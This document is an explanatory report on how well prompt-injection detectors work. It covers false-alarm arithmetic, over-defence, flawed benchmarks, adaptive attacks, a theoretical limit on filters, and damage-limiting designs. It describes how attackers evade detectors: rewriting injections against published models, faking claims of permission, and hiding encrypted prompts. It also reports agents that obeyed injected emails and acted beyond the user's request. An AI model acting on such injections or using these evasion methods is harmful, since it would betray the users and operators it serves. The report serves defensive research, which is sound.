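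The detection rate is the share of injections that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really contain an injection. All three depend on the threshold.

Suppose a detector scores five harmless texts at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and five injections at 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
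|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

No threshold classifies every text correctly, because the harmless text at 0.70 scores higher than two of the injections. Lecture slides from Chalmers, a Swedish university, show the same problem as two overlapping curves, one for normal behaviour and one for attacks. Moving the threshold to reduce missed attacks increases false alarms, and vice versa. Reducing both requires a detector whose scores for normal behaviour and attacks overlap less.

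A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good detector's curve rises steeply at the left edge, where false alarms are rare. The AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the share of pairs of an injection and a harmless text in which the injection has the higher score. In the example, this is true of 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. For an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, the left edge of the curve is more useful than the AUC.

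On the data collected for *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts at its default threshold. With false positives held to 1%, it caught 12.8% of injections, whereas Meta had originally reported 71% at the same false positive rate. In *PIShield* (2025), Prompt Guard had a high false positive rate, a high miss rate or both at every threshold.

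Some evaluations don't report false alarms. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, criticises the field for often overlooking how many harmless prompts a filter blocks.

### One injection in 10,000 documents

Suppose an application processes a million documents, 100 of which contain an injection. Its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

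| | Contains an injection | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are correct, so its precision is 0.94%. Here is how the precision changes with a better detector:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% |
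| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is an injection by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 95 in this case. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after an alarm they are only about 1 to 105. Cutting false positives to a tenth raises precision about ninefold, while catching every injection hardly improves it.

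Forgetting the starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. He argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how useful such a program can be.

An injection rate of one in 10,000 may be too high for ordinary web pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, the same detector's precision would be below 0.1%. But their count is a lower bound, and a company under targeted attack could receive far more injections. Precision measured on one stream of documents therefore doesn't apply to another, even if the detector's two error rates are the same on both.

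### Blocking or flagging

If the application blocks every flagged document, it loses about 105 harmless ones for each injection it stops. Blocking is worthwhile only if stopping one injection matters more than losing those 105 documents. That may be true for an agent that can make payments, but it's unlikely for an assistant that only summarises web pages. Many of the 95 injections wouldn't have worked anyway. If the model followed 8% of them, the highest rate in Khodayari and colleagues' tests, the application would lose over 1,300 harmless documents for each attack that would have succeeded. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, both ratios fall to a tenth.

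Flagging keeps the documents available, but someone has to check the flags. At two minutes each, checking 10,094 alarms would take one person about 336 hours. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a university lecture, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma on computer networks, where acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

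A second check of the flagged texts can help. Suppose it also has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. About 90 injections and 100 harmless documents would remain flagged, so precision would be 47%. Two text scanners are unlikely to make fully independent errors, because the same words can mislead both. The errors are more likely to be independent if the second check uses other information, such as the user's request or the action that the agent is about to take.

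An application can also respond to a flag by asking the user to confirm any email or payment that the agent proposes after reading the document. After a false alarm, the user then has to make an extra click only when the agent tries to do something risky.

### Over-defence

Some harmless documents are far more likely than others to cause a false alarm, which the example does not account for. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, use the term over-defence for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words that are common in injections. In one of their examples, a detector from the company ProtectAI classified "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an injection, with most of its attention weight on the word "ignore".

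NotInject is a set of 339 harmless sentences for measuring false alarms. The sentences contain trigger words, which ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of injections than in a collection of ordinary prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. After another automatic check, people reviewed all the sentences to make sure they were harmless.

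Li and Liu tested detectors on NotInject, on other harmless texts and on attacks:

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
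| GPT-4o, asked to detect injections | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard detected 97.1% of attacks but also flagged 336 of the 339 benign sentences in NotInject, so its high detection rate does little to show that it can tell attacks from harmless text. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model for detecting harmful content, flagged only one of those sentences but missed most of the attacks. A NotInject score is therefore uninformative without a detection rate, since a program that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

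Prompt Guard's results here differ greatly from the 22.8% detection and 2.9% false positives in Jacob and colleagues' test. The texts were different, and the two teams may also have counted the model's labels differently. Jacob and colleagues counted only the prompt injection label, not the jailbreak label.

#### Training against trigger words

Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, is a DeBERTa classifier. After training it once, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, and retrained the classifier from scratch with these texts added to the training data.

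They also measured what each addition to the training data did:

| Training data | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic collection | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| With 435 added examples in formats such as CSV and HTML | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| With those examples and the 1,000 harmless texts | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The added attack examples improved detection but made over-defence worse. The harmless texts reversed the rise in over-defence without lowering the detection rate. Retraining from scratch mattered, because continuing to train the existing classifier on the new data left it flagging 31.9% of the texts in NotInject.

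*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, renamed the detector and reported a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model. The 2024 version reported 30.8%, which is a relative gain in average accuracy from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points. A detector that flags 14.3% of ordinary harmless texts would raise over 142,000 false alarms in the example with a million documents. Benchmark texts probably look more suspicious than most emails, but the false alarm rate would have to be many times lower in practice for the detector to be usable as a blocker.

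The test may also favour PIGuard. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject sentences and the harmless training texts, apparently with the same prompt, so the classifier may have learned to treat that style as harmless. In Liu's later test, PIGuard flagged a fifth of one set of harmless tool results, which suggests that false alarms were still a problem.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained another detector on attacks and harmless texts that fit a particular application's context. They report far fewer missed attacks and false alarms on their own datasets, and good results on outside benchmarks.

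### Why scores fall on unfamiliar data

Developers usually combine several public datasets, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest, so the classifier is tested on new texts from the same sources it was trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of sharing sources between training and testing.

Fomin collected 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and harmless prompts. The main classifier was linear and scored the internal signals of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model, as the model processed each text. With the usual random split, the classifier's AUC was 0.996. When Fomin tested it on each dataset in turn after training only on the other 17, the AUC fell to 0.912.

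A classifier can do well in the usual test on this collection without learning what an injection is. The emails from Enron, a former US energy company, are all harmless, and those from LLMail, a Microsoft security contest, are all attacks, so a classifier can label them correctly by recognising where they came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so this shortcut works for much of the collection. Sources are also easy to recognise. When Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a text came from, it was right 86% to 97% of the time, depending on which internal signals it used.

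The drop depended on the dataset and the underlying model. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset that was half attacks, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. When trained without examples from InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in that set with Llama 3.1 8B but none with a small Qwen model.

Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts caused the whole drop. Removing the features that depended most on particular datasets barely changed the results, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points, so none closed the gap.

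This experiment didn't test text scanners, but they often train on the same public datasets and can learn the same shortcuts. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) note in *AgentRedBench* that open-source detectors also learn mostly from chat messages rather than tool responses.

### The source of the 7% to 37% figures

A widely repeated claim is that detectors catch only 7% to 37% of indirect injections. It comes from the same paper by Fomin, who compared three existing systems with the linear classifier:

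| System | Indirect injections detected | Tool-based injections detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 37.3% | not tested | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 27.4% | not tested | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to judge each text | 7.1% | 21.5% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's classifier, default threshold | 66.7% | 99.2% | 6.8% |

Promptfoo's *LLM Guardrail Benchmark Lies* attributes the whole range to Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, and also applies it to tool-based attacks. But the 7% is the result for the general language model acting as a judge, and the range is for injections in material such as emails, code and tables. Of the three existing systems, only the judge has a result for tool-based attacks.

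Fomin left the other two out of that test because their input formats have no place for tool definitions. This limitation applies to complete agent conversations, but an application can still give Prompt Guard 2 the plain text of a tool result. When Liu did this, Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the injections on both AgentDojo and τ-bench.

The low scores partly reflect what each system is for. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect only explicit overrides, and Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content. The judge's score depends heavily on its instructions. In a separate test of four prompts, detection ranged from 11% to 93%. With the prompt that assigned the model the role of a security analyst, the judge detected 93% of attacks but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

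Fomin's own classifier looks much better in the table, but it raises 17 times as many false alarms as Prompt Guard 2. When Fomin raised its threshold until both classifiers flagged 0.4% of harmless texts, it caught 20.5% of indirect injections, compared with Prompt Guard 2's 37.3%. At Llama Guard's false positive rate of 3.0%, Fomin's classifier caught 60.4%, compared with Llama Guard's 27.4%.

At the example's base rate of one injection in 10,000 documents, Prompt Guard 2's precision would be about 0.92%, almost the same as that of the hypothetical detector with a 95% detection rate. The precision of Fomin's classifier at its default threshold would be about 0.1%.

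### Simple firewalls and easy benchmarks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ask in *Indirect Prompt Injections* whether firewalls are all that agents need, or whether the field needs stronger benchmarks. Each of their two simple "firewalls" is a language model with a fixed prompt, not a keyword filter. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private information from the agent's requests to tools. The Sanitizer receives the user's task and each tool result, and rewrites the result without any suspected injection.

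They tested these filters on four benchmarks with GPT-4o as the agent. On the two that measure both security and completed work most usefully, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the results were:

| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| AgentDojo, injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
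| AgentDojo, Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| AgentDojo, Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench, none | 51.7% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| τ-bench, injection detector | 6.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench, Sanitizer | 59.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% |

The injection detector stopped every attack on τ-bench, but with the detector running, the agent completed only 6.9% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. If we compared only attack success rates, the detector would rank equal to the Sanitizer.

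Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks in their abstract, but their results don't quite support this. On InjecAgent, 0.3% of the basic attacks still succeeded. On Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced successful attacks from 68.8% to 16.3%. They attribute the remaining 16.3% to the benchmark, which counts any use of certain tools, even a harmless one, as a successful attack.

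They also report that the Sanitizer had no false positives. But they examined nine tasks that the agent had failed more often with the Sanitizer, and in two of them the Sanitizer had removed necessary information.

#### What was wrong with the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the near-perfect scores as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy, and they found faults in three of them:

- In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount of a bill, so it can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack. Some scoring rules are also too strict. One task fails if the agent sends the right message and then sends another. Correcting these faults raised task completion under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% for an undefended agent.
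- Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, even if the agent didn't choose them. When the agent could choose freely, successful attacks fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent can also get full marks for usefulness by calling every tool available.
- InjecAgent doesn't measure completed tasks, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

Because of the first two faults, some of AgentDojo's tasks make attacks look more disruptive than they are, and Agent Security Bench makes agents look easier to hijack than they are.

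Repetitive attacks are the more serious problem for judging detectors. Many use fixed phrases, tags or formatting that a language model can easily recognise. Dingeto and Leeney similarly criticise benchmarks that replay the same attack text in every run. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added deceptive attacks and attacks that adapted to the defence, the attack success rate against the Sanitizer in AgentDojo's Slack tasks rose from 0% to 30%.

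## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Even if the cleaning step works perfectly, so that the detector and the model both receive exactly the text a person would read, an attacker can still write an injection in ordinary, visible sentences. Whether such a sentence is an injection depends on who sent it and what the user has allowed, which the detector can't determine from the text alone. The attacker can also keep rewriting a message until the detector passes it, so a detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

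### Who may give instructions

A user has told her assistant to make any calendar changes that her manager asks for. If an email says "Please move the funding meeting to Friday," the assistant should move the meeting if the email is from the manager, but not if it is from a stranger. A text scanner gives both emails the same score because the words are the same, so any threshold either blocks the manager's request or lets the stranger's through.

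The sender's identity doesn't settle the question either. If the user had asked only for a summary of her inbox, even the manager's email wouldn't authorise the assistant to change anything. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections, and one of its labels depends on what the user authorised and which actions the system provides.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of work emails they wrote to differ in a single clause. The clause in one version claims that the assistant already has permission to act, for example under company policy, while the clause in the other makes a neutral request, such as asking to confirm a meeting. Neither version contains typical injection phrases. Meta's Prompt Guard separated the two versions with an AUC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 with 0.59, where 0.5 is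 no better than guessing.

This test is harsh because some of the neutral emails also invite an automatic reply, and neither detector is meant to judge claims of authority. The result suggests that the detectors can't recognise a false claim of permission from its wording, but it doesn't mean that they miss half of all injections.

Giving a model the user's request doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B a tool for sending replies and the same emails under two different user requests. The model replied in over 97% of cases when the user asked for replies. When the user asked only for a summary, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. The system prompt allowed the models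 to act on requests that matched verifiable company policy, which may have made them reply too readily.

Some detectors wrongly treat every instruction as an attack. *AlignSentinel* (2026) proposes three categories instead of two: text without instructions, instructions that fit the user's task, and instructions that conflict with it. A detector can only tell the last two apart if it has the user's request.

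Harmless wording can also hide a real injection. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors scored a politely worded injection inside a document at 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. The first score, from ProtectAI's detector, was low partly because of the surrounding document. That detector scored an instruction at 0.600 among meaningless filler but 0.007 among normal prose of the same length.

Some attacks contain no instructions. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, planted false facts in documents that a model relied on to answer questions. The attack succeeded in 81% of cases without a defence, 81% with PIGuard and 74% with Prompt Guard. One detector, Attention Tracker, cut the rate to 1%, but it blocked so many harmless documents that the application answered no questions correctly even when it was not under attack.

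Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can avoid both rejecting true claims and accepting false ones. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An assistant that rejects all such claims will ignore real approvals, and one that accepts them all will pay refunds that nobody approved. The argument assumes that the assistant can't check the claim elsewhere, such as in the company's approval system.

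### What attackers know

An adaptive attacker knows the defence or can test it, and changes the attack to suit. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to a model, which apply equally to a detector:

| What the attacker has | What this allows | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| the detector's weights | calculating how any change to a text affects its score | the developer has published the detector, as Meta has with Prompt Guard 2 |
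| its scores | learning whether a new version came closer to passing | a service returns a score for each text |
| only its verdicts | learning whether a text passed | the application shows an error when it blocks something |

An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may not learn whether the detector flagged the message. But they can often open an account with the same product and test messages there, so an operator shouldn't rely on secrecy. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They don't consider a defence secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day.

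Most tests of detectors are static, meaning researchers choose the attack texts before they know anything about the detector. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) warns that a defence chosen for its static scores can fail once an attacker works against it. Static tests remain common partly because adaptive ones cost more. The same paper has static results for 420 cases but adaptive results for only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 was too expensive. The 40 came from cases where the model was already vulnerable, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

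### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all n tries is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets past it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 50 tries, an attacker has a 92% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

| Detection rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
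| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For an attack to succeed, the model also has to follow the injected text that gets past the detector. Khodayari and colleagues found compliance rates of up to 8%. At that rate, each try would succeed with a probability of 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, and the attacker would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

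In practice, an attacker's tries aren't independent. A detector normally gives the same text the same score, so sending one message 50 times counts as one try. Different wordings of the same idea also tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, the detector always catches 95% of attack ideas and always misses the other 5%. An attacker who sends 50 versions of one randomly chosen idea then has a 5% chance of getting past, rather than the 92% chance they would have if the tries were independent. However, an attacker who finds an idea the detector misses can reuse it against any application that runs the same detector.

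An attacker who sees the detector's scores or verdicts can use them to decide what to change, so later attempts are more likely to pass than earlier ones. The 95% figure usually comes from a fixed collection of attacks, and it may be far too high for texts that someone has adjusted to this detector.

Operators can lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of tries. If an application blocks a sender after three flagged messages, the attacker succeeds only if one of the first three gets through, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, if the tries are independent. But an attacker with 20 email accounts gets at least 60 tries, which raises the chance to 95%. The phishing campaign that split "funding" had 148 domains active on one day, so a limit should also count similar messages from different senders.

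Alerts help because failed tries leave evidence. At a detection rate of 95%, 50 tries produce 47 or 48 flagged messages on average. A security team could notice the cluster and block the attacker before the fiftieth try, unless false alarms make it too hard to spot.

Neither measure works against private testing. Anyone who downloads a published detector can try thousands of versions of an injection on their own computer and send only one that passes, so the operator receives a single message and no alert.

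### Results against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including four separate detectors that screen a model's input or output. An automated attack that received each detector's score and verdict succeeded in more than 90% of cases against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% of cases against PIGuard.

Scores give an attacker more feedback than a stranger sending an email would usually have. But Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which over 500 participants found hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. In selected scenarios covering several kinds of defence, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

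Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user's instructions. According to Nasr and colleagues, detectors can't flag such texts without raising many more false alarms. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks. The researchers still consider detectors useful, though only as a limited part of a wider defence, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

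*Beyond Pattern Matching* cites an earlier evaluation of eight defences against indirect injection, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one. Newer models resist adaptive attacks for longer, but not indefinitely. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its external defences switched off, still withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after the full budget of 320.

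### PIShield and the conflict between stealth and effect

The main evidence on the other side comes from *PIShield*, a 2025 paper about a detector of the same name. PIShield runs the incoming text through a language model, by default Llama 3.1 8B. A small linear classifier then uses the model's internal signals at the last token to detect injected instructions. PIShield relies on the idea that a model trained to follow instructions must represent them differently from other text. In the paper's own tests, it missed 1.4% of injections and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts on average.

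The paper also tests PIShield against an adaptive attacker with full access to the language model and the classifier. An automated attack changed each injection both to get a low score from PIShield and to make the model give the response the attacker wanted. PIShield missed 2% of the resulting texts on one dataset and none on three others. The paper suggests that the two goals may inherently conflict, because changes that make the model more likely to follow the injection also make the text easier to detect.

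A conflict between evading detection and remaining effective is plausible for a detector that uses the model's own signals, but the test is weak evidence for it. The test used one gradient-based method for 100 rounds, on 100 texts from each dataset. Nasr and colleagues call such methods unreliable on language models and recommend others. The PIShield paper reports how many texts the detector missed but not how effective they were, so it does not show that texts became less effective as they became harder to detect.

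DataSentinel detects prompt injection by checking whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The DataSentinel paper reported almost no misses against adaptive attacks, but Nasr and colleagues then bypassed the detector in every case they tried.

*PIArena* allows a broader check of the supposed conflict, although it doesn't include PIShield. Geng and colleagues compared two kinds of fixed attack with one that adapts to the defence, and averaged the results over 13 datasets:

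| Detector | Average task score without attacks | Success of fixed attacks | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% and 72% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 30% and 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% and 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% and 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% and 0% | 1% |

The adaptive attack succeeded almost as often with Prompt Guard in place as with no detector, which suggests that evading detection does not greatly weaken an attack. PIGuard reduced the attack's success more, so evasion may weaken it somewhat. The two detectors with the lowest attack success rates also disrupted normal use the most.

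The model in these tests was small (4 billion parameters) and easy to attack. In a separate test on one dataset, plain injections succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o but only 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker may need more forceful text against a model that resists most injections, and that text may be easier to detect. The conflict could therefore be stronger for better-defended models.

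PIShield made many errors in an independent test, even though the attacks weren't adapted to it. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) placed injections in the middle of harmless documents and ran the published version of the detector on them. Depending on how much text it could process at once, PIShield caught 78% or 83% of the injections but flagged 48% or 49% of the harmless documents. It flagged 97.6% of harmless texts from a collection of instructions for chatbots, and none from Wikipedia. After Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained the classifier on documents like those in the test, it caught 99% of the injections and flagged 1% of the harmless documents.

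The published version of PIShield detects instructions in general, whether or not they are attacks, and the PIShield paper acknowledges that it may flag legitimate ones. This limits how much the conflict between stealth and effect helps the defender. An attacker may find it hard to disguise the fact that a sentence is an instruction, but doesn't need to in a mailbox full of ordinary requests. Either a colleague or an attacker could write "Please move the funding meeting to Friday", and it would be an instruction in both cases.

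### A theoretical limit on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can't be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model. In the paper's setting, an untrusted model produces harmful output in response to certain prompts, and the filter should block those prompts but let innocent ones through.

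The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which their author can solve quickly but which take everyone else a long time. A well-known puzzle uses a number n, the product of two secret primes. The task is to square a number r over and over, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with 2 and square ten times modulo 77, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The author knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the shortcut is still quick, but the repeated squaring takes a very long time, and adding more computers is assumed not to speed it up.

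In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful prompt using the puzzle's answer as the key, which produces bits that look random. A text generator uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker supplies the encrypted bits instead, so the output looks as innocent as any other text from that generator. A specially constructed model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the prompt and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this text from innocent text.

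The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's developer can test the model, but the filter has no full access to the model's internals when it is in use.
- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the encrypted bits.
- The model decodes the hidden prompt and obeys it.

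The first assumption fits most detectors, since a detector as large as the model would be slow and expensive. The last assumption doesn't fit ordinary products, whose developers have no reason to build a model that decodes hidden prompts in this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but say that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

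The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a fast outside filter can protect every model from prompt injection. It doesn't give a miss rate for any detector in use. The nearest practical case is an encoding that the model can decode but the detector can't. Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that rewrite prompts, using an additional assumption about watermarks (hidden marks in generated text that survive editing), so cleaning a text doesn't avoid the limit in principle.

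They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. A filter can still help an operator who only wants fewer successful attacks, but the operator needs other measures for the attacks that get past it.

### Limiting the damage when detection fails

#### Restricted permissions

An assistant can't misuse a tool that it doesn't have. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, Llama sent replies to about half of the emails when the user had asked only for a summary. If the application had withheld the sending tool for that task, Llama couldn't have sent any replies, regardless of what the emails contained or how it interpreted them.

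When a task needs a powerful tool, the tool's use should be narrowly limited. An assistant that answers email could be allowed to write only to people in the user's address book, and one that pays invoices could have a maximum amount per payment. The program that runs the tools has to enforce these limits, because an injection can override a rule that is only text in the model's prompt.

The agent's memory needs similar protection. According to *The Devil is in the Context*, once an agent stores a malicious rule, deleting the original message may not end the attack, and the rule may later reach the model as trusted guidance. An operator can stop the agent from saving rules while it processes untrusted text, or ask the user to approve each one.

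#### Confirmation of actions

A user who has to confirm an action can supply the information the detector lacks, which is whether the user wants that action. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to propose moving the funding meeting, the user can decline.

The confirmation screen should show the actual details of the action, such as the recipient, the amount and the full text of the message, because an injection can make the model's own description misleading. Frequent requests train people to click without reading, so an application should ask for confirmation only when an action is costly or hard to undo. Even then, confirmation won't catch everything. Someone who sees the right supplier and amount may still approve a payment to the wrong bank account.

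#### Separation of trusted and untrusted data

An application can also limit what untrusted text can influence. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the date of the funding meeting in an email and send the date to a colleague. A model that has seen only this request plans the steps: open the email, extract a date, and send it to the colleague's address from the contact list. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and may return only a date. An injection in the email can then produce a wrong date, but it can't add a recipient or attach a file. CaMeL and FIDES are published designs that apply similar security principles to agents.

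This approach depends on where text came from rather than how it is worded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* identifies origin as one of the properties that attackers can't easily change, and therefore as a better basis for a lasting defence. The application has to track the origin of data as it moves between steps. If it saves an email's contents in a note and later treats the note as the user's own writing, it loses the distinction between the two.

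Strict separation also makes an assistant less useful, because many tasks require it to act on what it reads, such as when a user writes "do whatever the organiser asks". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an assistant isolated from outside content would ignore even a genuine approval from the head of department. An application can recover some of this usefulness by checking for the approval in a system that the email's sender can't edit, and asking the user if it isn't there.
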